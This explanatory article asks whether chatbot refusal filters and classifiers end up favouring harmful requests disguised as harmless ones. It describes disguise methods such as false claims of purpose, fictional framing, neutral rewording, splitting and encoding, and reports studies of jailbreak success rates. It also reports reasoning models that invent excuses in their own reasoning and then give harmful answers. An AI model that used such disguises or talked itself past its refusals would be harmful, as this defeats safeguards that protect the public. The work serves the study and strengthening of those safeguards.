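# Do refusal filters select for harmful instructions disguised as harmless ones?

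## Refusal filters and disguised requests

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions. The companies that run them try to stop them from helping with dangerous activities such as making weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. One method is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests that seem harmful. Many companies also use a classifier, a separate model that labels requests, answers or both as harmful or harmless, and block whatever it labels harmful. A refusal filter is anything that blocks a request or an answer as harmful, whether it is a model trained to refuse or a classifier.

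People who want the blocked help can rewrite their request until it looks innocent. If the filter responds to how a request looks, the new version may get through where the plain one failed. A jailbreak is a request written to get an answer the model has learned to refuse.

### What refusal training rewards

The examples in a refusal-training set are simple. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on building backup refusal mechanisms into a model, pairs 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,500 everyday instructions with helpful answers. It also pairs helpful answers with 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be one example. Training then adjusts the model until it refuses the harmful requests and helps with the rest. Without the look-alikes, a model could do well in training by refusing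 anything with an alarming word in it.

Such training rewards a correct verdict on the request as written. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe this verdict as a yes-or-no decision, in which the model should comply fully if the request is safe and refuse if it is unsafe. They argue that a model trained this way learns when to refuse but much less about which answers are dangerous. To show this, they wrote two requests for the same hazardous technical information, one that read like a neutral engineering problem and one that sounded slightly more like someone planning to act. OpenAI's o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second.

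That is one hand-picked pair from a paper that argues for a replacement, safe-completion training, which grades the answer and which OpenAI used in GPT-5. The pair shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a later paper on more supportive ways of refusing, still describes current refusal techniques as largely a yes-or-no classification.

### What a classifier reads

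A company can retrain a separate classifier without changing the main model. In biology, OpenAI also trains the model and the classifiers separately so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, while an output classifier checks only the answer, often as the model is writing it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless material. They got past the output classifier by having the model answer in code words that look harmless without the request.

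The Anthropic team therefore tried a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Red teamers, people with permission to break a system's safeguards to test them, attacked both this classifier and the older pair of classifiers. The team counted a serious failure whenever one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, although two failures are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

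Newer products combine several of these layers. In GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the model's own refusals come first. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model that determines whether to block it. On the two more capable models in the family, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while it is being generated. A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

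### Two kinds of error

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful. Its filter blocks 18 of the harmful requests and misses 2, so its false negative rate (the share of harmful requests it misses) is 10%. It also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless requests, so its false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks) is 5%. Most of the requests it blocks (49 of 67) are harmless.

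Both rates depend on which requests are counted. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of ordinary chemistry exam questions and 26% of expert-level ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Larger versions generally made fewer of these mistakes.

Misses work the same way. Suppose 16 of the 20 harmful requests were plain and 4 were disguised, and both misses were disguised. The overall miss rate is 10%, but the filter catches every plain request and misses half of the disguised ones. If all 20 requesters used the same sort of disguise the next day, the same filter would miss about 10 of their requests.

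OpenAI built a deliberately hard test set, partly from borderline cases. On this set, GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. In biology, it caught 87.7% from the request and 89.7% from the answer, so each check caught some cases that the other missed. These rates don't indicate how well the monitoring works on ordinary traffic.

A filter can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and a company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably fine, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to pass. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique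 more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging work.

Better training can ease the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%. It said the new version still generally triggers on harmful content, but gave no figure for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

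A refusal filter with a wide safety margin catches clumsily disguised harmful requests, so the ones that still pass are those that look most innocent.

### The payload and the disguise

The two requests that Yuan and colleagues wrote had the same payload, the harmful thing the requester wants, and differed only in how they asked for it. A disguise is any change to a request that keeps the payload and makes the request look less harmful. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that now covers 272 studies, sort the known methods into families, and five kinds come up again and again in discussions of filters:

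- A requester can make a false claim of purpose or permission, such as being a researcher or having the owner's consent.
- Fictional framing puts the request inside a story or a hypothetical case.
- Neutral rewording replaces alarming terms with bland ones.
- Splitting breaks a task into parts that each look harmless.
- Encoding puts the text into a cipher, an unusual script or some other form that a filter may not read well.

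False claims are hard to deal with because many requests are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A penetration tester, hired by a company to find weaknesses in its network by breaking into it, asks for much the same help as an attacker would. In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic writes that the difference is context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request isn't enough to establish this, because a liar can claim the same job title as an honest tester.

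The problem also arises outside cybersecurity. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier that anyone can download, notes that topics such as violence or self-harm each include both harmful and legitimate requests. Its developers therefore specified both the behaviour to block and the contexts to allow, including journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. A usable filter needs some such list, but a dishonest requester might claim any context on it.

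Disguises also differ in how they get past a filter. Some, such as encoding, use obfuscation, which hides the content. Others use mimicry, which imitates an ordinary harmless request. False claims and neutral rewording are mimicry, and fiction usually is too. Splitting a request into parts is obfuscation if the parts look like scrambled fragments, and mimicry if they look like a series of everyday questions.

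A filter may catch obfuscated text but miss innocent-sounding coded language. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that changes of script, format or language can get past filters that match words. But obfuscated text tends to look odd, and few ordinary users write in cipher, so a classifier can learn to block it without working out what it says. Cunningham and colleagues saw something similar with scattered requests, which often became detectable once the model began to piece them together, because the result resembled the ciphers that their input classifiers had learned to block. Innocent-sounding coded language doesn't look odd and could still pass a classifier that read only the answer.

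Filtering out mimicry by blocking requests that look like biology research also stops biologists, whereas blocking ciphers inconveniences hardly anyone. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, partly because it says sophisticated actors know how to exploit the ambiguity by "making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits". It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment supports the existence of such actors but does not show that anyone has disguised a request to an AI model.

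Scores that combine all types of jailbreak don't help much here. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement could come from becoming very good at spotting obfuscation while hardly improving on mimicry, or from improving evenly on both.

### How selection could work on requests

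Selection, in the general sense, requires that things vary, that some variants succeed more often than others, and that something copies the successful ones. For example, an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in an infection but spares a few that happen to resist it. Those few multiply, and eventually the drug no longer works. No bacterium planned this, and the drug did not make any single bacterium more resistant.

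With refusal filters, the variants are different wordings of a request for the same harmful instructions. Some succeed more often than others because the filter blocks them less often. People and programs then copy the wordings that worked.

Jailbreak prompts come in many variations. Hong and colleagues gathered 445,752 of them from 48 sources, though such a collection shows what people have written down and is little evidence of what reaches a chatbot on a given day. Some of the programs they survey automatically generate variants, score them and keep the best. Copying also figures in Anthropic's proposed draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Two of its four measures are how many different tasks a technique works on and how easily other people could obtain it.

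To copy disguises that work, people need to know which ones work, and a visible refusal helps by showing them which ones failed. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026. It had launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Hiding the filter would slow the copying, but it would also mislead honest users whom it blocks by mistake, and Anthropic decided that the benefit didn't justify this.

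The comparison with bacteria fails in at least two ways. Requesters can think, so a person may guess what a filter reacts to and write a good disguise at the first attempt. The people who run the filter also respond, as Anthropic did when it retrained its classifier after the Amazon report. Evidence is needed to determine whether selection is a good description of what happens between these two groups, since the presence of all three ingredients does not establish it.

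Anyone who runs or regulates such a filter has to judge whether it removes attacks or pushes them into harmless-looking form. In the example of 1,000 requests, if all 20 harmful requesters settled on a disguise that the filter never caught, and the answers were as useful to them as before, the filter would prevent no harm. It would still block 49 harmless requests a day, and its log would show no attacks, just as it would if the 20 requesters had given up.

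## Stating the claim so that evidence can test it

To tell attackers who have given up from attackers whose disguise works, it helps to split the claim that filters select for disguise into four effects:

- Sorting is a change in the mix of requests that get through, with no requester changing behaviour. It happens whenever a filter blocks plain requests more often than disguised ones.
- Adaptation is requesters changing how they ask because the filter refused them.
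- Displacement is refused requesters moving to another model or tool.
- Deterrence is refused requesters giving up.

Sorting follows from the filter's block rates alone. The other three depend on what people do after a refusal, and one person can do several. For example, someone might try two disguises and then switch to another chatbot.

### One day of invented traffic

Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot one harmful request. 900 requests are plain and 100 are disguised. The filter blocks 99% of the plain ones and 40% of the disguised ones, so 9 plain and 60 disguised requests get through. Without the filter, the chatbot would answer all 1,000 requests, 10% of which are disguised. With the filter, it answers 69, which is 93% fewer, and 87% of those are disguised.

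A critic could report that nearly nine in ten successful attacks were disguised, and the company could report that it had stopped 93% of attacks. Both would be right, but neither figure includes what the 931 refused people did next. Some might turn to an uncensored model, one released without refusal training or with that training removed.

| What happens | Harmful answers from this service | Disguised share |
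|---|---|---|
| There is no filter | 1,000 | 10% |
| All 931 refused people give up | 69 | 87% |
| All 931 get their answer from an uncensored model | 69 (and 931 elsewhere) | 87% |
| The 891 refused plain requesters try once more, in disguise | about 604 | 99% |
| Everyone makes up to five disguised tries | about 990 | 100% |

In the fourth row, 60% of the 891 succeed on their second try, which adds about 535 to the original 69. In the last row, a person fails only if the filter blocks all five disguised tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

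Disguised requests make up at least 87% of successes in every row with a filter, including the two in which nobody rewords anything. A high share is therefore not evidence of adaptation. On the first try, 891 of the 931 blocked requests are plain, so a researcher who studied only blocked requests would wrongly conclude that attackers rarely use disguise.

The total, however, ranges from 69 to 990 with the same filter, depending on how persistent people are. Blocking more disguised requests helps less than you would expect from the rate for a single try. If the filter blocked 90% of them, about 410 of the 1,000 people would still succeed within five tries, and about 49 would if it blocked 99%.

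These figures assume that the filter has the same independent chance of catching each try. If it instead recognised 40% of the payloads however people worded them, five tries would get no more through than one, and 600 people would succeed. Limiting the number of tries would also reduce how many people succeed. With independent tries, 840 would succeed if the service closed each account after two refusals and nobody could open another.

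### Separating sorting from adaptation

Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem when the average of some trait changes in a population. Individuals with more of the trait may have left more offspring, or the offspring may differ from their parents. George Price's equation, which Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, splits the change into these two parts. One common form is:

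w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For the filter, let z be 1 for a disguised request and 0 for a plain one, so its average, z̄, is the disguised share. Let w be a request's chance of getting through, with average w̄. The symbol Δ means "change in". The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of wz minus w̄z̄. It measures sorting, and is positive when disguised requests get through more often than plain ones. The last term, the average of wΔz, measures people switching between plain and disguised requests.

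On the first try, the average chance of success is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069. The average of w times z is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.069 × 0.1, gives a covariance of 0.0531. Nobody has switched, so the last term is zero and the whole change comes from sorting. Dividing 0.0531 by 0.069 gives 0.77, the rise in the disguised share from 0.10 to 0.87.

Suppose the 891 people whose plain requests were refused each try once more with a disguised request, and we follow each person from the first request to the final result. About 60.4% of those who began with a plain request eventually get an answer, compared with 60% of those who began with a disguised one. How people started now makes almost no difference to whether they succeed, so the covariance is close to zero (about −0.0004). The switching term is about 0.535 and accounts for almost all of the rise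 in the disguised share from 0.10 to 0.985.

Counting requests instead of people gives a different split. The second tries bring the total to 1,891 requests, of which 991 (52%) are disguised. The filter then raises the disguised share from 52% of requests sent to 99% of those that succeed. On this count, adaptation accounts for a little under half of the rise and sorting for the rest.

Both counts are correct. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) points out that splits of this kind are pure algebra, and that they support causal claims only once the analyst has chosen a what-if comparison and stated what it holds fixed. Here the natural comparison is between the same group of people with and without the filter.

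The equation also describes an average and leaves out the total. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* derives it from the population's total, correcting for changes in population size. In the invented example, the disguised share rises by 0.77 while the number of harmful answers falls by 93%, and only the second figure measures harm prevented.

A rise in the disguised share over time doesn't show that filters select for disguise either. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but tended to remember songs as slightly simpler than they were. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that songs became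 simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity looked almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first simulation, was absent in the second and favoured complexity in the third.

The same could happen with requests. If only the 69 successful people came back the next day, and none of them changed how they asked, 87% of that day's attempts would be disguised. The share could also rise because people who were refused learned to disguise their requests, or because a disguise became popular online even though the filter caught it more often than plain requests. Telling these cases apart requires following the same people over time.

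### When a disguise is worth the trouble

Disguising a request takes effort, so whether people adapt depends on what they gain. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter messages with some effort. The adversary finds the alteration that would get a message past the filter with the least effort, and makes it only if getting through is worth that effort.

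In the invented example, disguising a request raises its chance of success from 1% to 60%. If the answer is worth $100 to someone, the expected gain is $59, and the disguise is worthwhile if they value the effort at less than that. The gain is smaller if the disguise makes the answer less useful. Without the filter, both kinds of request would always succeed and a disguise would gain nothing, so the incentive to adapt comes from the gap between the two block rates.

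The same reasoning helps explain persistence. If each disguised try has an independent 60% chance of success, someone who has failed five times has as much reason to try again as they had to try the first time. A person who follows this rule stops only when something changes, such as losing access to the account or realising that the filter detects the payload however they word it.

Dalvi and colleagues also explain why methods for handling ordinary changes in data don't solve this problem. Those methods assume that the data changes independently of the classifier, as when people start writing about new subjects, but adaptation by definition depends on the classifier.

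One test used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the simulated spammer did not change them. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate this spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

In another version, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, which is closer to the neutral rewording that people use on chatbots. The standard filter missed 408 messages and the redesigned one missed 164. Synonyms fooled the standard filter less often than added words did, but the redesign was less effective against them.

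Those results come from a simulation in which each side knows the other's costs and the spammer knows exactly how the standard filter works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how much an attacker would have to learn about a filter before attacking it. The redesigned filter also had an advantage, because it was built with knowledge of which alterations to expect.

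When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other in the added-words version, the two never reached a stable state. Once the filter had learned from the altered spam, it counted the spammer's preferred innocent words as evidence of spam, so the spammer stopped adding them. The filter then began to treat those words as innocent again, and its performance swung between two levels. If real filters behaved like this, the result of a before-and-after comparison could depend on when it was made.

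Honest people also have reasons to change how they present themselves. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Parents could then fill their attics with unread books.

In their model, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, then decides whether to alter the input. Contestant scores −1 for rejection and +1 for acceptance, so it makes a change only if doing so takes less than 2 off its score. The spammer follows the same rule, but in the spam model innocent messages never change, whereas here a good student may also game the test.

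Refusal filters are more like the school than the spam model in this respect. If a filter wrongly refuses a penetration tester, the tester has as much reason to rephrase as an attacker does. Records of people rewording after a refusal therefore include both attackers and honest users trying to explain themselves, so researchers have to judge the payload before counting a rewording as a disguise.

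The theory is less helpful for building a filter that takes all this into account. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some cost functions, but proved that no efficient method comes close to the best possible filter for every cost function unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally best classifier can be hard to find.

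Much of the research also covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. A person's best response to other classifiers is hard to calculate, as Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) explain in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*. They offer an approximate method, which *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) uses to help train classifiers. Filters built from language models are far from linear. The theory shows that people have an incentive to adapt to these filters, but it doesn't estimate how many will.

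### Giving up or going elsewhere

Time is one way to measure persistence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. Red teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the company records how many they get over time. It then compares the time needed with estimates of how long a novice attacker would be willing to keep trying.

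Suppose a harmful project needs 100 answers and someone could get 10 a day from an unguarded model, so the answers would take 10 days. If getting around the safeguards added 30 days in total, they would take 40. Anyone willing to spend only 20 days would fail, although no single refusal had stopped them. Bans also add delay, because each one adds the time needed to get a new account.

The model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer, and that everyone keeps adapting until their time runs out. It has no separate term for people who switch to another chatbot. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that a company can set them cautiously.

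This kind of deterrence can fail when people share jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on practically any question and is easy to apply, so once it spreads, the extra 30 days could shrink to almost nothing for everyone who has it. In an illustrative simulation, the estimated risk crossed the company's limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. It took that long because the simulation covers projects that take weeks or longer, and the delay would be shorter for harms that need only a few answers.

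Criminologists have studied what happens when a measure such as better locks or lighting makes a crime harder. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, with 574 observations in total. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the target, in 27%. When displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the gain, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police.

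So some people may give up when a filter refuses them. The European Crime Prevention Network argues in *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) that many offenders give up when they lose an easy target. But rephrasing a request or opening another website is easier than finding another building to burgle after meeting a new lock. The network also counts switching to another method as a kind of displacement, which for filters would include adaptation. The 26% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would persist after a refusal.

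Studies of ordinary chatbot use show the same range of user reactions to a disappointing answer. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected conversations and comments from users, describes them choosing whether to abandon the task, switch tools or try to repair the conversation. One participant stopped after a long coding session because continuing felt like too much work.

The larger *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations, and users took active steps in 78.7% of those where a problem arose. Its method did not capture people who left the chat, so it cannot separate those who gave up from those who went elsewhere. The users studied mostly had ordinary tasks and misunderstood requests, and someone seeking harmful help may be more or less persistent. Still, rewording is a normal reaction to a bad answer, so a study of adaptation has to allow for the rewording that would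 have happened without a refusal.

### What each effect predicts

Each effect makes a different prediction and needs its own comparison.

| Effect | Prediction | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | The disguised share is higher among successes than among attempts, even if nobody rewords anything | The same requests with and without the filter |
| Adaptation | People switch to disguise after a refusal more often than they otherwise would | Similar people asking for similar things, some refused and some answered |
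| Displacement | Harmful use of other tools rises as it falls on the filtered service | Other tools before and after the filter, with and without an influx of refused people |
| Deterrence | Refused people make fewer harmful requests across all tools | The same population's requests on every tool, with and without the filter |

Sorting is the easiest to test, because a researcher can run stored requests through the filter without involving the people who made them. Testing adaptation requires people, and a company can't responsibly answer dangerous requests just to create a comparison group. For subjects where a delay would do little harm, it could introduce a new filter to some users a few weeks before others. A chat log recovered from a criminal may show one person rewording a request after a refusal, but not what that person would have done after an answer.

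The criminology paper *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* attributes displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the target area, and then compares that fall with the change in crime in a surrounding zone. By the same rule, a rise in chatbot misuse elsewhere would count as displacement only if misuse had fallen on the filtered service. Misuse elsewhere is harder to observe, though, because an uncensored model running on someone's own computer sends no records to anyone.

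Deterrence is the hardest to establish. An account that becomes inactive after a refusal may belong to someone who has given up, moved to another tool or opened a new account. The company would need to observe the same person across accounts and tools to know which.

The number of disguised successes is a better test of adaptation than their share. In the invented example, 100 disguised requests succeed without the filter. Sorting alone raises the disguised share to 87% but cuts the number to 60, because a filter can only remove requests. If the 891 refused people each come back once in disguise, the number rises to about 595. A rise above the unfiltered number would therefore point to adaptation, provided that the same people were asking for the same things. A smaller number wouldn't rule out adaptation, since a few people could adapt while the filter blocked many others. To count disguised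 successes, researchers have to find the requests that the filter mistook for harmless ones.

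## Checking what the filter reacts to

A filter can classify a harmful request as harmless if it has learned to react more to signs of bad intent, such as an alarming word or a blunt tone, than to the danger of the answer. The signs and the danger usually occur together, so such a filter can do well on ordinary tests. To find out which one a filter reacts to, researchers change the wording of a request but keep the information requested the same.

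Yuan and colleagues did this on a small scale with the pair of requests they gave to o3, which reasons in writing before it answers. In the published part of that reasoning, o3 treats the neutral request as a technical calculation and moves on to the numbers. For the other request, it identifies instructions for something dangerous, concludes that OpenAI's policy forbids them and refuses.

### One request in several wordings

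In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran a much larger test with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request had an indirect version that implied the aim, a direct version that stated it, and a blunt version that softened nothing. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, and people checked a sample. Karne then gave each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times. The model answered at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

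The model refused 98% of the blunt requests on every try, but only 47% of the indirect ones. This gap is similar to that of the invented filter in the previous section, which blocked 99% of plain requests and 40% of disguised ones.

Karne graded the answers against the original request to address the objection that an indirect request is milder and deserves an answer. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

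Separate classifiers had the same weakness. Karne set four of them to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot requests. Meta's Llama Guard 3 then flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest gap of the four, flagging 76% and 59%. Softer wording got 344 requests past the model, and the classifiers each missed between 153 and 321 of those. At the same false positive rate, blocking every request that either of two classifiers flagged worked no better than using the best single classifier.

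*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also varied the stated intent. It has 115 sets of requests, each built around one task, with a clearly harmless version, a clearly harmful version, and a dual-use version that leaves the purpose open. Four paraphrases of the dual-use version in each set bring the total to 805 requests. Language models wrote the requests, and four student annotators checked them. The annotators judged that 97.8% of the dual-use requests had both plausible good uses and plausible bad uses.

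A model should help fully with the harmless version, give limited help with the dual-use version and refuse the harmful one. The researchers put the requests to 20 models and had another model grade the answers. On average, the five wordings of a dual-use request all got safe answers in 53% of sets, all got unsafe answers in 21%, and got a mix of the two in the other 25%. Part of that inconsistency may be chance, because most of the models ran at default settings that make answers vary between runs.

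A single wording picked at random would have drawn an unsafe answer for between 26% and 42% of the requests, and trying all five would have done so for 47%. If each try had the same independent chance of success, five tries would have worked for at least 78%, so rewording helped less than independent tries would. But these were plain paraphrases, and someone trying to disguise a request might do better.

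Models were most consistently safe when a request openly asked for a plan or procedure, and much less so when it asked for an explanation or help with troubleshooting. Keeping answers general did not make them safer, as graders marked 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests as unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones.

If a filter reacts to wording, it should also refuse harmless requests that sound bad. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested for both errors with 600 requests, each combining an alarming or neutral background with a dangerous or harmless question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 18% of the dangerous questions with neutral backgrounds and refused 65% of the harmless questions with alarming ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 84% of the former and refused 9% of the latter. The other ten models' rates fell between these or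 close to them.

Wu and colleagues attribute both errors to models relying on wording instead of consequences. The trade-off between the errors is weak evidence for this, since a model that refused more of everything would show it too. A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Persuasive rewording got Qwen2.5-7B to comply with 73% of harmful requests. A prompt about safety cut this to 35%, and a prompt to consider consequences cut it to 27%. Both prompts made the model refuse more harmless requests, but the consequences prompt had a slightly smaller effect. The consequences prompt did no better than the safety prompt against an attack that adds irrelevant text to the request.

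### How training could teach the wrong signs

An early explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They proposed two ways in which safety training fails:

- Competing objectives: developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. A request can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would go against the other two.
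- Mismatched generalisation: a model learns from an enormous variety of text, but its safety training covers much less. It may therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' attacks based on these two ideas worked on more than 96% of their test requests. They concluded that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers can use an ability that the model has and the mechanism lacks. The models they tested are now long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

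Encoding a harmful request is the obvious case of mismatched generalisation. Rewording it neutrally is another if the harmful examples in training are mostly blunt, and there is some evidence that public examples are. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, and found that an unusual number were openly alarming. According to the paper, even unskilled criminals rarely describe their plans in such incriminating terms. The private data that companies train on may be less blunt.

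Karne's attempts to retrain a classifier, Qwen3Guard, show how training data can create such a shortcut. In one attempt, the harmful examples used all three wordings, but the harmless ones were ordinary chatbot requests. The retrained classifier flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from less than 1%, because that wording had appeared only in harmful training examples.

Another attempt instead made the classifier miss more disguised requests. Karne trained the classifier on harmful requests in their original wording, and it caught 42% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. After Karne added 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it caught 4%. Most of these look-alikes use indirect language on sensitive subjects, as many disguises do, so the classifier learned to treat that style as safe. Look-alikes in refusal training could likewise make disguises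 more effective if the training data contains no harmful requests in the same style.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers can also look for the cause inside a model. As a model processes a request, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones to get a "direction". A new request's position along this direction, or its harm signal, is a rough measure of how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, then see whether its behaviour changes.

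Karne used steering to test what Qwen3Guard reacts to. Without steering, the classifier flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Karne computed a direction for bluntness from harmless requests alone and added it to the classifier's activations, leaving the text unchanged. The classifier then flagged 96% of the same requests, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. This strongly suggests that bluntness itself influences the verdict, although the test covered only one classifier and one method.

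Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harm signal at the end of the user's request and a different signal, for refusal, just before the reply begins. They then asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, according to their online summary, whereas adding the refusal signal generally left it at no. The refusal result is less convincing, because a push towards refusing could itself produce the word "no".

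How closely recognizing harm is tied to refusing depends on the model. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports a case in which the model did not refuse even after a very large increase in the harm signal. Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, however, almost always refused when steering changed how they interpreted a request. *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that can skip some of their layers, describes requests that a detector at layer 16 clearly identified as harmful. Whether the model refused them depended on a single later layer.

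If the signals are separate, a disguise can work in two ways. It can lower the harm signal, so that the model takes the request for a harmless one, or it can leave the harm signal high and suppress only the refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found examples of both when they compared successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of disguise | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the answer |
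|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording the request | Low | High | High |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The rewording result is odd because the model complied even though its refusal signal was high. This suggests the harm and refusal signals don't fully determine what a model does. But the fall in the harm signal agrees with Karne's measurements on Gemma, where softer wording lowered the signal even though the payload stayed the same.

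The last column matters for filters because it shows that the harm signal rose as the model wrote its answer, even when it had been low for the request. By then, though, the model had usually committed to complying. Chua and colleagues retrained the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both before and during the reply. This cut the average success rate across four kinds of attack by more than three quarters.

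### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

If recognition and refusal are separate, further training might damage one but not the other. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested openly available models that had been trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%, although the training had nothing to do with safety.

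These requests were not disguised, but in some cases the models' written reasoning added a harmless explanation, such as that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction. Such explanations appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model, so they account for only part of the change. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether the same requests were safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The models could still recognise harm, as the separation would predict.

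However, Yong and Bach examined 102 cases in one model, s1.1-7B, and found that the harm signal fell after a sentence containing an excuse. When they regenerated the sentence until it contained no excuse, the signal hardly moved. Raising the signal artificially after an excuse made the model refuse again. An excuse therefore seems to work partly by making the request look less harmful to the model, much as a user's rewording does. A detector that checks the request before the reasoning starts would probably catch more of these cases than one that checks afterwards.

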